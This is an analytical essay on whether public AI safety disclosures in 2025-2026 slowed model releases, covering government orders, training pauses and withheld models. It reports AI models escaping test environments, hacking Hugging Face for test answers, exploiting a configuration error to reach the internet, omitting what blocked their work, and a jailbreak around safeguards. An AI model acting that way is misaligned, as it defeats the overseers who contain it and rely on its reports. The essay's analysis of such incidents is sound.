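In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

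Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat such tests, so rivals could check CAISI's result themselves. But the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the evaluation to argue against relying on foreign models. DeepSeek released its next major version, V3.2, that December.

If anything, the comparison was reassuring for American developers, because the warning was about another group of models. It gave them no new reason to doubt their own safeguards, and any that had been following their American rivals might even have felt more justified in doing so.

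The International AI Safety Report has no national slant. About a hundred experts write it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a panel nominated by some 30 countries. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It reviews published research, so leading developers already know most of it. It might help executives who hadn't followed the research, but no developer appears to have attributed a delay to it.

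### Italy blocks ChatGPT in 2023

Italy showed that a regulator could quickly get a chatbot taken offline. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the data it trained on and didn't check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' information. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks.

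The Italian authority published its reasons, which applied to any chatbot trained on data from the web. Google left the European Union out when it expanded its chatbot Bard that May, and launched there only in July, after Ireland's regulator complained of receiving too little information. Google was probably reacting to European privacy law in general, not just the Italian order. The dispute was about privacy, so developers could not learn from it whether their models were dangerous.

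### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

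In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company complied but disputed the evidence, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases.

The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but rivals could easily have checked its claims if they had seen the researchers' report.

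Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on June 30. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back.

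The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the order probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but had never used one this broadly. The article also mentions speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

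That suspicion affects what rivals could learn from the order. Suppose they think the government would issue such an order 60 percent of the time if a model were dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The order is then as strong as bad news with an accuracy of 0.86, which is enough to break the cascade in the worked example. If they also think there is a 30 percent chance that the government would have acted against Anthropic regardless of the evidence, the equivalent accuracy drops to 0.66, and the cascade continues. These percentages are invented. Published reasons would have helped rivals judge how much of the order was about danger.

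No rival seems to have withdrawn a model in response. Amazon, Microsoft and Google did join Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. A government could use a scale like this in an order to tell other developers how serious the problem was without revealing the technique. Some European lawmakers instead called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

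### A request to OpenAI, and rules that nobody could read

Within two weeks of the order, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and released it to everyone on July 9, after CAISI tested it further.

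OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become the default. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that companies needed no permission and that the timing was entirely up to them. That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a rival's models off the market in an evening, so it had good reason to think that refusing would harm its business.

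OpenAI's delay therefore isn't a sign that developers had started using their own evidence again. The order against Anthropic may not have caused the delay either, since OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models.

The administration was turning such case-by-case dealings into a system. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to let officials evaluate models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order on June 2 then called for a voluntary framework. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones to cover, and could examine the covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them.

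On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft framework for evaluating AI models in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) says the process would apply only to closed models, which users can't download. That would exclude most of the leading Chinese models and the models that developers are least able to withdraw after a mistake.

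On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Amodei called it only a start.

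The accord disclosed no new evidence of danger, and it leaves the companies to police themselves. At most, each signatory learned that its rivals had publicly accepted the same general duties. As with the pacing letter, this knowledge helps only if the companies can check one another, and outside evaluators are the only part of the accord that might make that possible. Amodei later noted that the accord recommends steps much like the embedded evaluators Anthropic had adopted.

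### The pause in code-breaking research

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results.

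All of this stayed secret for months. On December 2, the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important encryption methods were weaker than people had believed. *The New York Times* revealed the request to OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. On December 5, the two companies said in a joint statement that researchers at each had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced restrictions on their models but no pause.

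Sources told Reuters that there had been one. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the story, Anthropic had been on hold since October, Google had practically stopped in November, and OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less certain that all three had complied. If the sources are right, the NSA got three fierce competitors to stop valuable work, which no public warning from a government seems to have done. But the work they stopped was a line of research, not the training or release of a model.

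The companies had found the weaknesses themselves, so the NSA could tell them little about the danger. They more likely complied because of the agency's authority, or because they were reassured that their main rivals would have to stop too. OpenAI's Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Few customers pay for new ways to break encryption, so he may be less accommodating about ordinary releases, which bring in more revenue. He had also objected to the much shorter restriction on GPT-5.6.

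The public warning of December 2 led Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their move to stronger encryption. They didn't need to know how the attack worked, because the replacement already existed and switching early had little downside even if the warning was exaggerated. An AI developer that hears a vague warning about its next model has no precaution with so little downside.

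It isn't known whether any developer outside the three stopped similar research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said the delay at Anthropic was almost two months and noted that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind. The news may encourage foreign developers, who now know that American models got far enough to worry the NSA.

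### What the public learns from governments

| Case | What the government knew | What it published | Who told the public more |
|---|---|---|---|
| British agent tests | Records of all 122 runs | Counts, methods, the worst cases and its own mistakes | A second tester reported similar behaviour |
| Evaluation of DeepSeek | Its own test results | A detailed comparison | Anyone can repeat the tests |
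| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report on the jailbreak | Neither the order nor its reasons | Anthropic |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | A preview of the model and later test results | A denial that it had granted permission | OpenAI and unnamed sources |
| Vetting of unreleased models | Classified test results | The executive order, but not the framework | Unnamed sources |
| Cryptography request | Findings from three developers | A general warning about encryption | The press, then OpenAI and Anthropic |

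A government that examines several developers' unreleased models can combine some of the private evidence those developers hold. But if it doesn't share the result, other developers still see only who released what.

Secret vetting could even make a deployment cascade start sooner. In the worked example, private evidence has an accuracy of 0.7. If officials also quietly stop half of all unsafe models and no safe ones, and rivals know this, a first release multiplies the odds of safety by 4.7 instead of 2.3. A second developer with bad evidence then puts the probability of safety at 0.67 instead of 0.5, so it releases too, and one release is enough to start a cascade. Following is reasonable if the vetting is that good. If it isn't, rivals who assume it is will give each release too much weight, and they can't check while the tests are classified.

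Other developers can't count the failures either. VandeHei reports, without naming them, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. This is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence in July that companies decide for themselves. A published list of rejections, even one without technical details, would show other developers that models of a certain kind had failed. Without one, they may assume that a rival hasn't released a model because it is short of chips.

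When developers choose which assessments of their models to share, favorable ones reach the public more easily than unfavorable ones. For example, Anthropic itself told the public that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. A full account of a weakness in encryption gives attackers most of what they need, and developers might stop volunteering their models if testers published everything they saw. But AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it named both Anthropic and OpenAI within a week of discovering the problem. It could do so partly because its report described how agents had behaved and gave attackers little they could use. Many findings about models that cheat, deceive or ignore instructions are also of little use to attackers.

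Governments can also share evidence across borders without publishing it. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It could carry warnings to Chinese developers, whom American orders cannot reach, but the Chinese government would have to pass the warnings on and the developers would have to believe them.

The NSA is considering rules that would further limit who sees the evidence. They would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it. Developers would then know less about what their own models can do and would have to rely on the NSA to tell them.

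## Pauses and releases from August to December 2026

The American government dealt with developers mostly in private in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced several pauses of their own. Between August and December, OpenAI twice halted part of its training and withheld a new model, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies kept releasing models during those months.

| Date in 2026 | Stopped or delayed | Released | Comment |
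|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 (disclosed) | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning | | Work on customer products continued |
| Early September | | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | The model OpenAI had rated Critical for cyberattacks |
| September | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | | Announced on September 25 |
| September 28 | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | | Its researchers had raised concerns |
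| October 12 | | Meta: Muse Wonder | No known pause at Meta |
| November 9 | | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Three weeks before Anthropic announced its delay |
| November | | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI never shipped version 6.1 |
| November 30 (disclosed) | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, from November to January | | Current models stayed on sale |
| By early December | | Google: Gemini 4; Moonshot AI: Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi is the leading Chinese model that anyone can download |

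Most of the pauses concern training. A model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and later goes through reinforcement learning. A halt in reinforcement learning can hold up a model that is nearly ready. Anthropic delayed pretraining, which affects a model that customers would not see for months, so its delay could not have affected any release in the table.

### OpenAI's two halts in training

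Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its best models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI disclosed this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. It was prioritizing safety and alignment research for the move to new, more secure systems.

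Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, and reports that work on customer products continued. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training the model significantly more powerful than Astra, and within about another two weeks it put Astra on the market. The pause took time and money but didn't delay OpenAI's next product for long.

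OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company described them as part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable. But its written statement begins with the break-in and the worrying test results for Astra, and says both added urgency. Either way, OpenAI was responding to evidence about its own models.

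The second halt lasted 11 days, from September 20. OpenAI announced it on September 25, just after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and Condon (2026) connected the two in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a more specific cause, which was that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. A rival that relied on the first account might have checked how its agents used public websites, but it would have learned more by looking for similar errors in its own research systems.

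OpenAI used the second halt to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on October 1. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's maintainers have since released updated versions. The halt therefore produced evidence that other companies could use, including those that don't train AI models.

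OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again. Under its August rules, staff are expected to pause a training run or test that causes a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Outsiders will probably never hear about most of these short pauses, so public announcements understate how often OpenAI stops work.

Computing power was also short in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to close its $200-a-month subscription to new customers. Pausing some training might have freed chips to serve existing customers, which would have offset some of the loss from the halt. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, and the security work it described would have been elaborate for a cover story.

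### The model that OpenAI withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer holding back a release because of its own evidence. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it would not ship the model as planned. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

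News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the release. Beaumont (2026) called it a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while the Otago Daily Times (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. That version turned out to be cancelled, since the next Astra model to reach customers was GPT-6.2 in November.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, whereas in April 2025 it had overruled its expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o. OpenAI had comparable models to point to, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month. In an unbroken deployment cascade, OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra whatever its researchers found.

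That doesn't prove that public disclosures had reopened a cascade, because OpenAI may never have been in one. Its own troubles since July are enough to explain why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Persistence had been part of the problem in July, and GPT-6.1 Astra was even more persistent. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding it, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which had launched only weeks earlier.

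The extra time seems to have helped with the fault OpenAI had named, but not with everything. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with GPT-6 Astra, and about the same scores on most alignment tests. In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

### What Anthropic delayed

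On November 30, in the second of two essays about pacing, Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reporters described this in two ways. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describe a delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a pause in a release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) uses both descriptions.

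The passage from Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* shows that the six-week delay applied to pretraining, not to launches. The confusion probably arose because Amodei also describes two other delays in the essay. Anthropic had recently held back general releases of new models until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei doesn't name the models in that passage or say how long each launch was delayed.

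Amodei also wrote that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had caused the delay in training. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide. His statement doesn't rule out that discoveries other than incidents contributed to the decision. Anthropic's models had been finding weaknesses in encryption that autumn, an ability that would make a stolen model more dangerous, but nobody has shown that this influenced the decision.

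For rivals, a delay without an incident is weak evidence of danger. In the worked example, when a developer holds back because of a bad test result, other developers multiply their odds of safety by 0.43. If they think there is a 50 percent chance that it would have held back anyway because it had adopted a stricter standard, the factor is 0.76, so they have much less reason to follow. Amodei probably meant his explanation to show that Anthropic was being careful, but it also let competitors conclude that they didn't need to look for a new problem in their own models.

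Outsiders can't easily check how much work Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public commitment would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. By then, Anthropic had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company. They could answer this question better than a whistleblower if they could see training schedules and publish their findings.

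The staff moves are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 others. Many came from the teams that make the models more capable. If Anthropic had only wanted good publicity, it could have announced the delay without reassigning them.

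Investors didn't seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after their debut. The rise may have had other causes, such as relief about the rumours then circulating about Anthropic and encryption. But it suggests that at least this developer could delay training without an immediate fall in its share price. Customers had nothing to react to, since the models they were using stayed available.

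### Critics of the six-week delay

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI could develop, thinks six weeks should be compared with the time needed to make superintelligent AI safe. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that this would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so making it safe probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

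In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy, arguing that rivals copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safeguards, and that Anthropic could set an example from second place. The disagreement is partly about what the release record shows. If competitors adopt Anthropic's safeguards but also match its launches, Anthropic has both raised standards and sped up the race, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

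Amodei also proposed a legal limit on how soon any company may use a new model to build the next one. Nolan reports that Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period. The trial may show whether waiting periods are workable, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested.

### Endorsements within nine hours

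Anthropic and OpenAI had both talked since the summer about pacing, which means slowing development so that safeguards can keep up. Pacing is weaker than pausing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes the safety advocate Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

Amodei published his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and the industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

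Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, according to Berkowitz. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct.

The four endorsements came too quickly to be independent assessments, but they weren't simply copies either. Altman had already discussed a possible joint slowdown with his staff. Hassabis spoke last, after three competitors, when his silence would have been noticed. Endorsing an essay whose details were still open committed them to little. Altman sent a stronger signal by postponing OpenAI's stock market listing, a bigger sacrifice, which he attributed to the amount of safety work ahead. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he accepted that the shift towards safety would mean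 giving something up and said it would be worth it.

That night David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know their statements were "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Both companies have since done some of what he asked. OpenAI halted training eight days later and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after that, and Anthropic delayed its pretraining in November. But OpenAI stopped because of specific faults and might have done so without the essay. Anthropic's delay is a better example of a company keeping a promise to slow down, because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

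After Anthropic described its summer pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not case-by-case decisions to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to decide case by case whether to slow down for the rest of the year.

### The antitrust suit and pausing alone

Six days after the endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to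 wait for one.

Whatever its merits, the suit makes coordination riskier. Companies willing to slow down if others do need some way to say so, and lawyers may now advise executives to say less. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. President Trump offered little hope of a slowdown led by Washington. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers.

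Each pause in the table was one company's own decision and required no agreement. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that other developers could still follow such a pause. In his plan, a leading developer stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and announces what it has done. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. If the others don't follow, it resumes training.

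Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. Irving thinks it is no easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that their rivals pause too than to get them to pause unilaterally, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which companies seldom do.

Like his plan, Anthropic's delay, announced four weeks later, involves transferring staff, but the condition for resuming is different. Anthropic will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its own security and alignment, and Amodei said it could wait beyond January if it isn't. That condition doesn't depend on what competitors do, so the delay gives them no particular reason to join in.

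OpenAI issued its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of a leading lab should worry about the speed of AI as if someone else controlled it. An executive who expects competitors to continue could sincerely want limits and still believe in building smarter AI, but the statement gives those competitors no reason to expect OpenAI to stop.

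### Whether releases came more slowly

OpenAI's numbered models allow a rough comparison of release intervals before and after July 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9, 2026, which makes six updates in 336 days, or an average of one every eight weeks. GPT-6 Astra followed eight or nine weeks later, so the break-in and the two-week halt did not visibly delay it. The wait for GPT-6.2 Astra was between seven and 13 weeks. If OpenAI had shipped GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, customers would have had a new version within about four weeks of GPT-6 Astra.

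These intervals are too few and too irregular to show a trend. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was about three months and the next was about a month, so a two-week halt could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation. OpenAI also chooses what counts as a new version. GPT-5.6 would have reached the public sooner if the White House hadn't asked for a limited launch.

Anthropic's record is harder to summarise because the company sells several lines of models. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, with Claude Opus 5.5 in between. The government order that took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June complicates any comparison with earlier months. Anthropic says it postponed some launches, so its releases would presumably have come faster otherwise.

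OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released five major models from September to November, or about one every two and a half weeks, so customers would not have noticed a slowdown. But METR had found that AI was speeding up research, at least at Anthropic. Without any caution, models might have arrived more often or improved more with each release. Caution may therefore have slowed developers somewhat despite the steady schedule, but how much can't be determined from the release dates alone.

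The effect on training is clearer. OpenAI's two training halts lasted 25 days in total, or 18 percent of the 137 days between its disclosure on July 21 and December 5. This figure is rough because each halt covered only part of the company's training, while some Astra work and the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

### Developers that kept going

No other leading developer is known to have announced a comparable pause in training or release. Leaders at Google and SpaceXAI endorsed pacing in September. Google reportedly halted code-breaking research at the government's request, and it had released Gemini 4 by early December. Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July letter, and Meta released Muse Wonder two weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. By November 9, Meta had added a cheaper model, Muse Ember.

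Google and Meta may have delayed work without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to announce their delays, because they had described their own break-ins in detail and were under pressure to show what had changed. But rivals could not take an unannounced delay as a sign that they could safely slow down too.

Berkowitz said Chinese developers were not having "the same kind of we'd-better-stop moment". Amodei had acknowledged in September that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. By that measure, a six-week delay could use up nearly half the lead. Amodei gave a larger figure, writing that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Six weeks is between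 an eighth and a quarter of that.

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present pace while an American company waited. If they make progress partly by learning from American models, fewer American releases would slow them down too, and the delay would reduce the American lead by less. If other American companies used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, Anthropic would lose more of its own lead, but the country's lead would not shrink as a result.

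## Why most disclosures did not slow releases

AI developers kept releasing models after nearly every disclosure, and there are at least six possible explanations. The disclosures may have offered weak evidence or repeated what developers already knew. Rivals may have blamed the problem on one company's carelessness, or developers may have responded to bad findings by adding safeguards instead of delaying releases. Competitive pressure may have mattered more than developers' beliefs about risk. Companies may not have expected one another to stop, or there may have been no deployment cascade to break.

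Releases alone can't show which of the six explanations is right, because all six predict them. Suppose a developer under heavy competitive pressure releases after bad news 95 percent of the time, and one under light pressure does so 85 percent of the time. A release is then only 1.12 times as likely under heavy pressure as under light pressure, while a decision to hold back is three times as likely under light pressure. The few cases in which a developer held back are therefore the most useful for telling the explanations apart.

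### Weak or familiar news

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the argument that July's break-in was nothing new. According to this argument, models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best human hackers, so a model that hacked a company to get test answers only combined the two. The post goes on to criticise people who played the incident down.

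News that a developer already expects can't change its estimate of its model's safety by much. Suppose a developer would put the probability that its model is safe at 0.60 if it knew that models like its own break out of tests, and at 0.85 if it knew that they don't. If it already thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they do, confirmation lowers its estimate from 0.625 to 0.60. If it thinks the chance is only 20 percent, the same news lowers its estimate from 0.80 to 0.60.

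Familiar warnings should therefore have little effect, and Jacob Coxon's resignation fits, since executives already knew most of what he told them about the risk. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit nearly as well. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a blog post from August 2026, lists earlier events that had already shown most of what people found shocking in July:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks.
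- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instructions to do so.

According to the post, people in Washington soon forgot the Chinese case and hardly noticed the other two. The post suggests that July's news had more effect partly because the labs themselves stressed that it mattered. The April escape was reported deep in a 244-page system card, so no developer could assume that its rivals had read about it.

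### One company's mistake

Rivals could also have decided that only OpenAI was at fault. *We have been warned* notes that several cybersecurity experts blamed "human failure" and concluded that OpenAI's test environment must have been inadequate. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* describes a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", but also blames the model's misalignment. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that keeping close track of what agents do was "101 of agent monitoring".

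A developer that accepts this interpretation has no reason to delay its own model. It might check the security of its tests or do nothing, as rivals apparently did after xAI blamed Grok's posts praising Hitler on a faulty change to the chatbot's instructions.

Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence against this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called it a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure and wrote that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. But by then Anthropic had found break-ins of its own. A developer that never searches its records can keep believing that only OpenAI was careless, so the belief may last longest at the companies that have searched least.

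### Findings that led to safeguards

When published test results show that a model is dangerous, developers may add safeguards instead of stopping. Amodei makes the best case for this in his second essay, where he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. On this view, a bad result should delay a release only for as long as it takes to build the new safeguards.

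OpenAI began selling Astra about a month after warning that it might be critically dangerous. It added new monitoring and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a handful of partners. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales to companies defending themselves against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. The finding that Astra might be dangerous therefore also made it easier to sell to those customers.

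GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern poorly because OpenAI withheld it for being too persistent, a fault that a developer can't easily filter out. A classifier can block questions about pathogens, but a model that exceeds its instructions may do so on any task. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause.

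This explanation accounts better for how developers responded to their own findings than for how rivals responded. A rival without a comparable test result had nothing to build safeguards against, unless it treated the published result as evidence about its own model.

### Competitive pressure and expectations about rivals

The July pacing letter described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. If that pressure was the main reason most disclosures did not slow releases, we would expect executives to become more worried without changing their schedules. That is roughly what happened in the autumn, when the heads of the leading labs endorsed a slower pace but most of their companies kept launching major models.

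OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and postponed its stock market listing, and both decisions are evidence against the view that competitive pressure kept disclosures from slowing releases. But OpenAI lost fairly little by withholding the model, so that decision shows only that the pressure was not overwhelming at the time.

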